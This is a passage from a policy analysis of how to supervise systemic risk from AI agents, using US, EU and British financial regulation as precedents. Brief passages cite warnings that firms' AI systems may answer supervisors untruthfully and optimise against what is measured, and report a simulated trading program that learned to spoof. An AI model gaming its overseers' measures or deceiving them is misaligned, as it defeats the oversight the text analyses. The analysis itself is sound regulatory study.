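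The supervisor may come to put the secondary aim first. Britain's former Financial Services Authority was responsible for both the soundness of firms and their conduct in the market. Allen cites an official review which found that, before 2008, the authority had favoured efficiency over stability. Allen also sees a conflict within the FSOC's mandate. It must respond to threats to the system, but it must also persuade investors that the government will not rescue large firms, which makes it harder to prepare a rescue in advance.

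In March 2026 the FSOC proposed guidance that would treat obstacles to economic growth as potential risks to financial stability, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The council would also consider whether existing regulation was such an obstacle. Growth matters to stability because borrowers default more often in a weak economy. But if a law on agents copied this reasoning, the supervisor could call both a new safety rule and the absence of one a threat to stability, so its mandate would hardly limit it.

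Competition is harder to separate from stability. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* proposes reviewing competition and consumer protection policy alongside changes to financial rules, because the cost of building large models keeps out new suppliers and makes it expensive for customers to switch. With more suppliers, fewer customers would be exposed to any one fault. But Demekas reports that competition can push banks into riskier lending by reducing their profits, though it can also make loans safer by lowering the interest borrowers pay. Studies across countries disagree about which effect is stronger.

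The supervisor should therefore have to account for its effect on competition, but should not have to maximise competition. Congress took roughly this approach for electricity. When FERC reviews a standard, it must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how the standard affects competition. If an AI supervisor wanted every platform to pass a test costing $5 million, a reviewer could accept its engineers' judgement of the test and still ask whether a cheaper one would keep small platforms in business.

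### Early financial mandates were vague too

A legislator might reasonably ask why supervising AI agents requires a better definition than supervising finance did. The BIS notes that an imperfect definition did not usually stop work on financial stability. It cites a 2006 survey in which all 28 central banks that replied considered themselves responsible for financial stability, yet in 2011 fewer than half of central bank laws mentioned it as an objective. Haltom and Weinberg (2017) trace the Federal Reserve's larger role in financial stability to the late 1960s, and describe the full scope of central banks' mandates there as still ambiguous.

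This is good evidence that a supervisor can start without a perfect mandate, but it does little to show that a vague one is enough. The 2006 survey came just before the worst financial crisis in decades, and those central banks believed they were responsible but did not prevent it. They also had advantages that a new AI supervisor would lack, including long-established reputations and the power to lend money in an emergency.

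The BIS says an explicit goal helps because authorities usually need to restrain risk while the economy is doing well, when restraint is unpopular. An AI supervisor would face the same difficulty when telling hospitals to pay for a fallback for a model that had worked perfectly for three years. It could defend that demand much more easily by citing a law that requires appointments to continue if any one model fails than by citing a general duty to promote stability.

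## Whether the supervisor could see enough

Imagine a country with 100 banks and 400 hospitals. The bank regulator finds that 30 banks run their payment agents on one AI model. The health regulator finds that 120 hospitals run their scheduling agents on one model. Each sees 30% of its sector relying on a single supplier, and each asks a rival supplier whether it could take on those customers in an emergency. The rival has room for 130, enough for either the banks or the hospitals, so neither regulator is alarmed.

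But both sectors rely on the same model. If it fails, 150 organisations will need the rival on the same day, and 20 of them will get nothing. The regulators can discover this only by pooling their data. Even then, the percentage won't reveal the problem, because it is still 30% across the two sectors. Someone has to notice that both lists contain the same supplier and compare the total number of organisations using it with the rival's spare capacity. The overlap may also be hard to spot, because banks might report a product called PayRight and hospitals one called CareDesk without knowing that the same model runs both.

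A supervisor required to keep services running when any one model fails would have to find such overlaps in advance. The ESRB depends on other authorities for its data and the FSB cannot demand any, so the best precedent for collecting this information is the FSOC's research office, the OFR.

### The office Congress built

Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* reports that senior American officials found during the 2008 crisis that they lacked data on the financial system, particularly outside the heavily regulated banks. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) add in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that the authorities could not legally combine much of the data that did exist. Congress created the Office of Financial Research in 2010 to fill these gaps for the Financial Stability Oversight Council and its members.

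Under the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office*, the office can make rules only about what data firms report and in what form, so it cannot tell a bank how to run its business. Its director can subpoena data from a financial company, but must first find in writing that the office needs the data for its legal duties and has coordinated with the company's main regulator. A court can enforce the subpoena and punish a company that still refuses. Like the FSOC's power to designate non-banks, the subpoena power covers only financial companies, so the office could demand data from banks about their AI models but not from a typical AI developer.

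The U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* divides the work between two centres. The Data Center collects, checks and stores data. The Research and Analysis Center develops measures of systemic risk, evaluates regulators' stress tests and investigates market disruptions.

One of the office's first projects was to standardise how records identify companies. When Lehman Brothers collapsed, its trading partners struggled to add up what it owed them, partly because their records listed its many subsidiaries inconsistently. The legal entity identifier solves this by giving each company a unique 20-character code. The Congressional Research Service credits the OFR with leading its adoption in the United States. Private organisations now issue the codes, and a committee of more than 80 public authorities oversees them.

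### Five trillion dollars that regulators could not see

The OFR's biggest recent success concerns repo lending. A repo works like a short-term loan with a security as collateral. The borrower sells the security and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. Lehman lost most of its repo funding as lenders grew worried about its mortgages. The American repo market has four segments, and regulators could already see individual trades in three of them. In the fourth, borrower and lender deal with each other directly, without a clearing house or an outside custodian.

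The FSOC first recommended collecting data on non-centrally cleared bilateral repo in 2016, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions*. A pilot with nine dealers followed in 2022, when the office's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data* put the market at more than $2 trillion. The final rule, issued in May 2024, requires daily reports from firms with at least $10 billion outstanding in these trades. Brokers and dealers began reporting that December, and other financial companies in July 2025.

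The new data made over $5 trillion of lending visible, in addition to the $7 trillion regulators could already see. The $5 trillion was more than twice what the Office of Financial Research had anticipated. Other researchers had come closer. The Office's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) puts the whole market only about $700 billion above earlier estimates. But the new collection also shows who is lending to whom and against what collateral, which an estimate of the total doesn't.

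The office collected data from both sides of the market. Funds, asset managers and similar firms had about $1.5 trillion of these trades with partners that do not report to the office, so a survey of dealers alone would have missed them. A supervisor that asked only AI developers about their customers could have a similar gap in its data, because a developer may not know what a software company builds on its model or who buys the result.

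The other is the nine-year delay between the recommendation and the full collection, even though the office had the legal power throughout. Repo lending still existed at the end of those nine years, but an AI supervisor that took as long would have missed many generations of models.

### Why the office shrank

Treasury figures show how quickly such an office can lose its staff. The table counts staff in full-time equivalents, taken from the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. The US government's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

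| Part of the office | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 (estimate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 29 | 10 | −66% |
| Technology Center | 68 | 22 | −68% |
| Research and Analysis Center | 40 | 24 | −40% |
| Leadership and support | 52 | 16 | −69% |
| Total | 189 | 72 | −62% |

The office's spending was $100.5 million in 2025, and the Treasury plans $62.0 million for 2027. The estimate for 2026 is $85.5 million, but almost all of the difference from 2027 is one-off costs such as severance pay. The office also closed a computing platform on which all the FSOC's member agencies could analyse data together. It had gone through smaller cuts before. Its workforce fell from 210 to 152 in fiscal 2018, according to *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026), and the Biden administration later rebuilt it.

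Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, argues that the office duplicates other agencies' work. In 2025 his committee proposed to end the office and save $300 million, while keeping enough money for SOFR, a benchmark interest rate that relies partly on the office's data. The Senate's parliamentarian kept the measure out of that year's budget law, and the Treasury cut its staff instead. Critics have also accused the office of collecting more than the law allows and of putting firms' data at risk from hackers, though Kutler notes that it has never had a data breach.

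More than 50 former officials and academics, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, wrote to Congress to defend the OFR. One of them, Greg Feldberg of Yale, points to private credit in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*. In this $2 trillion market, which is growing by 20% a year, asset managers lend directly to businesses. The OFR, the FSOC and the Federal Reserve had all reported that they lacked the data to understand it fully.

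The two sides also disagree about whether cutting the office would save money. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* concludes that the cut would not reduce the deficit, because large financial firms pay for the office through fees. The Congressional Budget Office, however, expected the House's version of the cut to reduce the deficit by $292 million over ten years.

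The Congressional Research Service reviewed the office's products one at a time. The Federal Reserve and academics publish similar research, and others could reproduce many of the office's risk measures. The data on bilateral repo would be harder to replace, because another agency would have to collect them and might not have the authority. Scott's argument is therefore reasonable for much of the research but weak for the data. Yet the research centre lost the smallest share of its staff, while the data and technology centres lost about two-thirds of theirs.

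A harder criticism is that the office has not obviously prevented anything. The Congressional Research Service doubts that, over 15 years, the OFR and the FSOC have spotted threats early so that others could act, as they were meant to. Feldberg replies that the office's researchers warned about a risky hedge fund trade in government bonds long before markets seized up in March 2020. But Feldberg also says the researchers later concluded that this trade was not the main cause of the trouble, so their warning is only modest evidence that the office can detect threats early.

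### Which records a supervisor of agents would need

For agents, the equivalent of the repo data would be the register of which essential services run on which models, along with information on how agents connect and fail. The table gives one possible list of the data to collect.

| Record | Who would supply it | What it would show | Main worry about disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version behind each essential service, and the fallback | Hospitals, banks and other service providers | Shared dependence | Attackers could use it to choose targets |
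| Customer numbers, spare capacity and dates of updates | Model developers and cloud companies | Whether customers could switch, and whom a bad update would reach | Trade secrets |
| Links between agents at different firms | Agent platforms | How far a compromise could spread | Business relationships |
| Serious faults and near misses | All of the above | Patterns across sectors | Lawsuits and lost customers |
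| Logs of what an agent read and did | Whoever runs the agent, only after an incident | How a failure began | Patients' and customers' personal data |

In the opening example, the first two records would be enough to find the 20 organisations without a fallback. They would take less work to provide than logs, since most hospitals could answer the question about models in an afternoon if suppliers had to tell them which model a product uses. A size threshold like the repo rule's $10 billion would exempt small firms. It should be based on the importance of the service as well as the size of the company, because a small software firm might schedule half a country's operations.

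Existing codes can identify the developer and the hospital, but the register would need to give PayRight and CareDesk their own codes, each linked to the code of the model and version it runs on. Dodd-Frank gives the FSOC's members three years to adopt a data standard from the OFR before the OFR can apply it directly to the firms they regulate. A deadline of a few months would be more sensible for agents.

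Confidentiality matters even more here than in finance, because a criminal who found a flaw in one model could use the register to find victims. The supervisor could publish totals and restrict the named list to a few people. Under the OFR's law, regulators that receive the office's data need the FSOC's permission to pass them on. The U.S. Code's *Office of Financial Research established* also requires rules that generally bar staff from working for a financial company for a year after they last saw confidential data. A similar ban on working for AI companies would protect trade secrets, but it might put off the engineers the supervisor wants to hire.

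Most of the staff would not have to be leading AI researchers. At the OFR, 97 of the 189 staff worked in data and technology in 2025. A supervisor of agents would need similar people to chase late reports and clean up inconsistent ones. It would also need engineers who understand how platforms connect agents, specialists who can model how failures spread through a network, and people who have run a hospital or a power grid and can tell whether a documented fallback really exists. The AI institutes could lend model testers. The OFR's law already allows other federal agencies to lend it staff free of charge. The OFR is also exempt from the civil service pay scale, so it can offer its own recruits more.

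### Keeping up with the firms

Collecting the right records may not be enough if firms' AI systems act faster than a supervisor's staff can read those records. Danielsson, who directs a research centre on systemic risk at the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, think financial authorities are already falling behind. Supervisors work with PDF reports, occasional inspections and conversations. A bank's AI can produce every report in the required format while looking for ways around the rules, such as borrowing through derivatives that the rules treat more leniently.

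They also expect AI to make the danger harder to notice. AI may absorb small shocks and amplify large ones, so an authority that watches day-to-day volatility could conclude that AI has made the system safer. A dashboard that counts agents' failures could mislead a supervisor in the same way while more hospitals move to one model.

Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to track, almost continuously, which AI systems each institution uses, where they come from and what data they were trained on. They want AI specialists to sit on financial stability committees and work beside the existing analysts. They also propose emergency lending that starts automatically. To gather more information, they suggest a direct link between the supervisor's AI and each firm's, which would not require banks to hand over their data. The supervisor could ask every bank's system how it would react to a sudden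 fall in bond prices, then combine the answers to see whether they would all sell at once.

Asking firms' AI systems how they would react to a shock could reveal herding that no register would show. But it relies on truthful answers, and Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn that such systems will optimise against whatever the supervisor measures. Supervisors would have to compare the answers with what the systems did in past shocks.

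Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning for authorities that cannot share data. Each authority trains a model on its own records and shares only the resulting weights, which the authorities combine into a common model. Danielsson and Uthemann consider the weights much less sensitive than the records because they believe nobody can trace the weights back to them. They are too confident about this, since researchers have recovered passages of training data from language models. In any case, the two regulators in the opening example only need permission to compare two lists.

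A more elaborate design appeared in December 2025. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of oversight for AI in finance:

- Software beside each model checks its behaviour and can stop it within milliseconds.
- Each firm combines the signals from all its models.
- Agents run by regulators read anonymised data from many firms and look for collusion or growing concentration.
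- Independent auditors check the rest.

Kurshan and colleagues' case study concerns spoofing, in which a trader places orders it intends to cancel in order to move the price. In earlier simulations, a trading program told only to make a profit learned to spoof, and training against a detector pushed another program back to honest trading. Kurshan and colleagues describe where such detectors could fit in their four layers, but they did not build or test the whole system, and nobody has deployed it. The simulations support the idea of a detector beside a single model, but they give hardly any evidence that regulators' agents could spot trouble across a market.

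The third layer comes closest to a systemic supervisor's job. Anonymous data could show that 150 organisations share a model, and Kurshan and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that can compute such a total without revealing any firm's entry. But in an emergency the supervisor would have to know which hospitals to call. Under their proposal, regulators could also send compulsory updates to every firm's controls. A faulty update could then stop agents everywhere at once, much as the CrowdStrike update crashed Windows machines. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied and independently designed controls, but these would help only if regulators also released updates in stages.

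### A separate office or analysts in the same building

The case for a separate research office is partly about trust. Feldberg sees the OFR's lack of regulatory power as an advantage, and a company might be more open about a near miss with analysts who cannot fine it. A separate office can also serve several regulators without favouring one, and its researchers have less reason than a regulator's own staff to play down a risk the regulator missed.

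The OFR's decline is the best argument for putting the analysts inside the supervisor instead. After most of the OFR's staff had left, banks kept operating and regulators kept issuing rules, so few people outside finance had a reason to notice. A supervisor that needed its analysts' evidence to defend its orders in court would notice the loss much sooner. Analysts who work alongside supervisors can also learn what the supervisors are worried about and ask a company a follow-up question the same day. Danielsson and Uthemann prefer this arrangement for AI expertise, though central banks have often put that expertise in their data, IT or innovation departments.

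The choice depends largely on who supervises. A council of existing regulators would need a separate office, because otherwise each member's analysts would study only their own sector and nobody would look at the 30 banks and the 120 hospitals together. A dedicated agency could do this combined analysis itself and give outside researchers secure access to check it.

In either case, the law should protect data collection as well as the organisation that does it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill in January 2026 to set minimum budgets and staffing for the OFR and the FSOC. That would help, but a fully staffed office can still collect the wrong data. The law could also require quarterly publication of the share of each essential service that depends on its most widely used model. That duty would be harder to neglect quietly, because anyone could see when a figure was missing.

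## Whether warnings are enough or binding powers are needed

A supervisor that finds a dangerous shared dependence still has to get someone to reduce it. It could publish a warning and hope that hospitals, banks and their regulators respond, or it could order the supplier to act. The ESRB and the FSB can only persuade, but the FSOC can put a financial company under a new regulator even if the company objects.

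### Four designated companies

In July 2013 the FSOC designated the insurer AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. It added two more insurers, Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014.

GE Capital got its designation lifted by shrinking. It had more than $500 billion in assets at the end of 2012 and relied heavily on short-term debt, which had become hard to renew in the 2008 crisis. In 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. When the council lifted the designation in June 2016, GE Capital had less than half its earlier assets and far less short-term debt. This is the best evidence that designation can make a company safer, though General Electric's shareholders had other reasons to want a smaller finance arm.

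The same incentive could fail to reduce risk with AI agents. An agent platform might escape designation by selling half its customers to a rival that uses the same model. Each platform would then look less important, but a fault in the model would stop as many agents as before.

The council ended AIG's designation in 2017, after the company had become smaller, and Prudential's in 2018, even though it had grown. The Federal Reserve had proposed special standards for the insurers in 2016 but never finished them, so both companies spent years without the tailored rules that designation was supposed to bring.

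### Why MetLife won

MetLife sued and won in March 2016. The judge objected that the council had failed to consider costs and had departed from its own 2012 guidance in two ways. The guidance committed the council to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the council assumed that MetLife was in distress and studied what would follow. The council had also committed to looking for damage serious enough to hurt the wider economy, but it never estimated how large the losses would be.

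The second criticism seems stronger than the first. Few people expected AIG to need a rescue before it got one in 2008, so a supervisor that designates only companies likely to fail may miss the dangerous ones. But if the supervisor instead assumes that a company fails, it should at least estimate how much damage the failure would cause.

No appeals court ruled on the question, because the government dropped its appeal in January 2018. The judgment has still been influential. The council's latest proposal would require it to weigh costs and assess the likelihood of distress, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes is consistent with the ruling.

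A supervisor of agents could easily face the same lawsuit. Nobody has enough experience to reliably estimate the chance that a particular model will fail next year. A statute could settle this in advance by letting the supervisor assume a failure, while requiring it to estimate how many services would stop and what its remedy would cost.

### Guidance that changes with the administration

The council has repeatedly rewritten its approach to designation. The table compares the last two versions with the proposal it published in the Federal Register in March 2026.

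| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Risky activities; a single company only if that fails | No fixed order | Risky activities; a single company only if that fails |
| Must benefits justify costs? | Yes | No such test | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into distress? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage that counts as a threat | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of finance's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

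Under an activities-based approach, the council asks existing regulators to make a risky practice safer at every firm that engages in it. The council argues that this stops risk from moving to less regulated firms and avoids burdening only one competitor. Travis Hill, chair of the federal agency that insures bank deposits, told the council that designation means "picking winners and losers", according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The fund industry's trade association welcomed the proposal in Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026).

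Opponents, including the consumer group Public Citizen in its *Comment to FSOC*, object that the proposal would make risky firms harder to designate. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) likewise concludes that it would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. The council acknowledges that putting activities first and weighing costs may delay action where designation would have worked better.

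Part of the delay would come from giving companies a new chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary review, the council would identify fixes that the company or its regulators could make, and would generally expect them within 180 days, before starting an in-depth review. This is sensible for a company that can fix its problem, but the model behind an agent platform's agents could change in that time.

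No final version of the proposal is publicly known as of early December, so the 2023 guidance appears to remain in force. The council voted unanimously to publish the proposal on 25 March and took comments until 14 May. It was still working on the final text on 15 July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the council approved a budget and the minutes of its July meeting when it met on 29 September, but does not mention a vote on the guidance.

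Looser guidance did not lead the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to resume designating companies. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The FSOC said the committee had not met because the council had not selected any company for designation. Other committees kept monitoring risks, and member agencies told the inspectors that the council could do its job without those meetings.

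Perhaps no company deserved designation in those years, but the power is also easy to leave unused because the Treasury secretary or any four members can block a designation. Some current members are openly sceptical of the power. Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, wants Congress to correct what he considers a flawed system, and the head of the agency that supervises national banks worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private lawyer.

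Another weakness of the activities-based approach for AI is that it depends on a regulator having power over the activity. Bank regulators could, for example, require every bank to keep a tested fallback for its agents. But if no financial regulator has power over the company causing the problem, under the proposal the council would recommend legislation in a report to Congress. The council would quickly reach that point with an AI developer, which it also could not designate.

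### A recommendation that worked

The FSOC had more success in 2012, when it pressured another regulator. Money market funds invest people's cash in short-term debt and traditionally kept their share price at $1. In September 2008, a fund that held Lehman Brothers debt could no longer maintain that price. Investors pulled about $300 billion from similar funds within days, and the Treasury stopped the run with a guarantee.

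The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, wanted stronger rules, but in August 2012 three of the five commissioners declined to support her plan. That November the FSOC published three options that it might formally recommend. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC would have had 90 days after a final recommendation to adopt the measures or explain in writing why it would not. The SEC published its own proposal in June 2013, and in July 2014 it adopted new rules that required funds that large institutions use to invest in company debt to let their share price move. The FSOC never had to finalise its recommendation.

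The pressure seems to have helped, but it was not the only cause. The SEC's economists had produced a new study that answered some of the commissioners' questions, and the commission had a new chair by the time it acted. The pressure also went beyond a warning, because Treasury secretary Timothy Geithner had urged the council to consider using its designation powers if the SEC did nothing.

The new rules did not prevent another run in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to support the funds. One of the rules let a fund block withdrawals if it ran short of cash, which probably encouraged investors to leave before withdrawals were suspended. The SEC abolished that rule in 2023. The FSOC had gotten a regulator to act, but the remedy was partly wrong.

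### How often European authorities complied

The ESRB grades responses to its recommendations on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant. It can also accept a good explanation for doing nothing, so a favourable grade does not always mean an authority followed the advice.

The ESRB's repeated assessments of housing markets suggest that warnings alone were usually not enough. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks from house prices and mortgage debt: Austria, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. It reviewed them again in 2019 and sent formal recommendations to six, then sent one to Austria after another review in 2021. The ESRB took this stronger step with seven of the eight countries within about five years because it still saw too much risk and too little action.

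The recommendations produced some quick results. Within months of publication, Luxembourg created a legal power to limit mortgages, and it set limits from January 2021. Austria had binding limits by August 2022, although it let them expire in 2025. Housing risks changed over the period, so a second intervention does not prove that a government ignored the first.

Other governments took much longer. In December 2011 the ESRB recommended that each member state make an authority responsible for macroprudential policy and have the necessary laws in force by July 2013. Spain set up a dedicated authority in 2019. Italy's law establishing one took effect in January 2024, more than ten years after the deadline, and the ESRB could record the delay but had no power to make Italy act sooner.

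This record is encouraging if a warning about agents goes to someone who can act on it. Luxembourg could respond to the ESRB by changing its own mortgage law. But a health regulator warned about a shared model might be unable to make the developer repair it, however seriously the regulator took the risk.

### How fully FSB members adopted bank standards

The FSB's members have adopted most of the bank standards agreed after 2008, including the extra capital required of systemically important banks. Their governments had agreed soon after the crisis that banks needed to be stronger, and their existing regulators could write the rules.

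Adoption slowed as the crisis receded. In December 2017 the Basel Committee completed the last major part of its post-crisis rules, which limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Members were to apply it from January 2022 but postponed this by a year because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan had most of it in force by early 2024. The EU applied most of it from January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risk, and Britain chose January 2027. American regulators published a draft in July 2023, but after banks campaigned against it, they did not adopt it in that form.

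The delays reinforced one another. The European Commission partly justified its postponement by citing uncertainty over American rules, since European banks compete with American ones. An agreement on AI agents could weaken in the same way if one country exempted its platforms from an expensive test.

Even a member that clearly fails to meet the standards does not have to change its rules. In 2014 the Basel Committee rated the EU's bank rules "materially non-compliant", partly because they exempted many derivative trades from a capital charge, but the EU kept the exemption. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) faces similar limits outside banking. In *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026), it acknowledged that progress on international payments would depend on what member countries and private companies did.

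### Powers over technology suppliers

The EU and Britain have already extended financial supervision to some technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities oversee suppliers that the financial sector depends on. Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect the same month.

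| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury, after consulting the financial regulators |
| First results | 19 companies in November 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| Chance to object | Six weeks to respond | A reasonable period to respond |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes | Demand information, make rules, give directions |
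| If the company refuses | Daily penalties for withholding information; in the last resort, financial firms may have to stop using it | Public censure or limits on serving financial firms |

The first EU list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. Several of these companies develop AI models or sell access to them, but the list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Nagaraj and Lee found in August 2026 that no regime yet treated the developer of a general AI model as a critical supplier. Given this list, their finding is fair if it refers to companies designated because of their models. A bank can use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud. The authorities can then question Amazon about its service, but they have much less power over Anthropic.

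CrowdStrike was not on the first list either, although its faulty update had crashed millions of computers sixteen months earlier. A supplier can therefore cause a very large outage and still not be covered by the regime.

Designation in the EU is milder than it was for MetLife. One of the three authorities becomes the company's lead overseer. The company has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation, and the overseer can publicise a refusal. A company that withholds information faces penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €1 million a day. The Act does not impose these penalties for rejecting a recommendation. If the danger is serious enough, national regulators can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the company's service.

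That last power may be hard to use. If half of Europe's banks ran their payment agents on one supplier's platform, telling them all to leave could cause the disruption the regulators were trying to prevent. The British regulators' power to direct the supplier would be more useful here, because they could require it to fix a fault while the banks kept operating.

Britain has been slower to use its regime, whose strong powers apply only once a company has been designated. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for having designated no companies a year after the rules took effect, and wanted major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026.

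### Designating an agent platform

The FSOC's record suggests that a milder designation, which leaves an organisation's main regulator in charge, is more likely to last. In July 2012 it designated eight payment, clearing and settlement organisations in this way, and all eight are still on its list. The comparison with agent platforms is imperfect, since few people would dispute that a major clearing house matters to the financial system. It still supports a light first step for agent platforms, with stronger orders as a separate decision.

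The body that will supervise a platform should also have the power to designate it. The FSOC designated insurers and then had to wait for the Federal Reserve to write their standards. A dedicated AI agency could both designate platforms and write their standards. A council could also do both if it had its own staff and could take the light first step by simple majority, with no veto for the chair. Financial regulators are the wrong choice to supervise the whole ecosystem, because they have no authority to judge what a platform's failure would do to hospitals.

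Whoever holds the power should have a duty to use it. The European authorities must publish and update their list every year, while the British Treasury has no such deadline. A yearly deadline would require the supervisor to publish a decision, though not to designate any particular platform, and would make it easier to notice if a committee never met.

The procedure could combine American and European practice. Suppose the supervisor proposes to designate a platform whose agents handle appointments and drug orders at 300 hospitals. The supervisor sends the platform the evidence, and the platform has six weeks to correct mistakes in it or show that the hospitals could manage without the platform. The supervisor then publishes its reasons, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. From then on, the platform must report serious faults, admit inspectors and take part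 in tests of the hospitals' fallbacks.

If a test shows that 120 hospitals cannot order drugs when the platform's model stops, the supervisor could first recommend a repair and set a deadline. The platform might offer a cheaper repair, such as a simple ordering system that works without AI. If the platform made neither repair, the supervisor could order one after estimating its cost and how many hospitals it would protect. A court could review that order quickly, while the duty to report faults stayed in force. The platform could ask the supervisor to lift the designation at the next yearly review, but moving 150 hospitals to another company that uses the same model would not be enough.

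## Who could intervene in an emergency, and how

Designating an agent platform would take weeks, but criminals could seize control of it overnight. Someone would then have to stop the agents from doing harm while keeping the hospitals that rely on them supplied. An engineer can stop a million agents in minutes by cutting off their access to a model. If the company behind the agents collapses, keeping a hospital's drug orders moving takes money, staff and legal control of the company's systems. Recent proposals for AI emergencies deal mostly with stopping agents, so banking is a better guide to keeping services running.

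### How authorities take over a failing bank

When an ordinary company fails, a bankruptcy court can spend months dividing what is left among its creditors. A bank's customers may need their money the next morning. Governments therefore use resolution, an orderly public procedure for taking over a failing firm while keeping its essential services running. In 2008 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could do this for insured banks but not for big investment banks or insurers, as FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2023) explains. Congress filled the gap in 2010 with the orderly liquidation authority, which works in five steps:

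1. **Recommendation.** The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each vote for a takeover by two-thirds. The SEC replaces the FDIC in this vote if the company is a broker, and the head of the Federal Insurance Office does so if it is an insurer.
2. **Decision.** The Treasury secretary consults the president and decides. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, the secretary must find, among other things, that the company is failing or close to it, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.
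3. **Court.** If the company's directors consent, the secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, according to the U.S. Code's *Judicial review*. If they refuse, a federal court has 24 hours to decide whether the secretary's main findings were arbitrary and capricious. If it does not rule in time, the takeover goes ahead.
4. **Takeover.** The FDIC usually plans to take over only the parent company and move its subsidiaries, still open, into a temporary "bridge" company. FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* adds that trading partners cannot cancel certain financial contracts for one business day, and that the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the bridge company going. The parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors take the first losses.
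5. **Account.** The secretary must notify leaders of Congress within 24 hours, and the FDIC must report publicly within 60 days.

No Treasury secretary has yet used this authority, so nobody knows how well it would work.

The EU sets three conditions for resolving a bank: the bank must be failing or likely to fail, no private or supervisory measure could prevent its failure in time, and resolution must be in the public interest. Authorities used this procedure for Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. The European Central Bank declared the bank to be failing on the evening of 6 June. By the next morning the EU's resolution board had sold it to Santander for €1, and its branches opened as usual.

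### The weekend that Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many American technology start-ups, gave the authorities even less warning. On the afternoon of Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and on Friday they tried to withdraw another $100 billion. California's regulator closed the bank that morning and made the FDIC its receiver.

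Deposit insurance covered only a small part of the deposits, and thousands of companies did not know whether they could pay their staff. On Sunday evening the Treasury secretary protected every deposit, after two-thirds votes by the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The FDIC opened a bridge bank on Monday and sold most of the business two weeks later.

The authorities used an older law for insured banks, but it also required several bodies to agree. They agreed within a weekend because the law already specified who had to vote and what they could do. So a council of AI regulators need not be hopelessly slow, although agents could do a lot of damage in a weekend.

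Preparation was weaker, as the bank had filed its first resolution plan only three months earlier. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets must generally file a full plan every three years, and the deposit-taking arms of the eight largest groups must file every two years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026). The FDIC now wants these plans to focus on what it would need to sell a bank over a weekend or run it briefly while finding a buyer.

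### Orders to keep the power on

The US energy secretary can protect a service more directly. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the secretary can order companies to generate, connect or deliver electricity in an emergency, such as a sudden shortage, without first holding a hearing. On the day of the August 2003 blackout, the secretary used this power to switch on an undersea cable between Connecticut and Long Island that a permit dispute had kept idle. If the companies cannot agree on payment, FERC can set it.

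A time limit on an emergency order offers little protection if the official who gave the order can keep renewing it. The US energy secretary's emergency orders expire after 90 days if they may conflict with environmental law, but the secretary can renew them. In May 2025 the secretary ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open just before its planned closure, then renewed the order repeatedly. Critics said there was no emergency.

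In 2015, Congress added a separate power for attacks on the grid. The president must first identify the emergency in writing, and the energy secretary's orders then last at most 15 days unless the president makes a new finding. This is a better model for AI agents than section 202(c), though it would be better still if someone outside the administration had to approve an extension.

### What would replace capital and deposits

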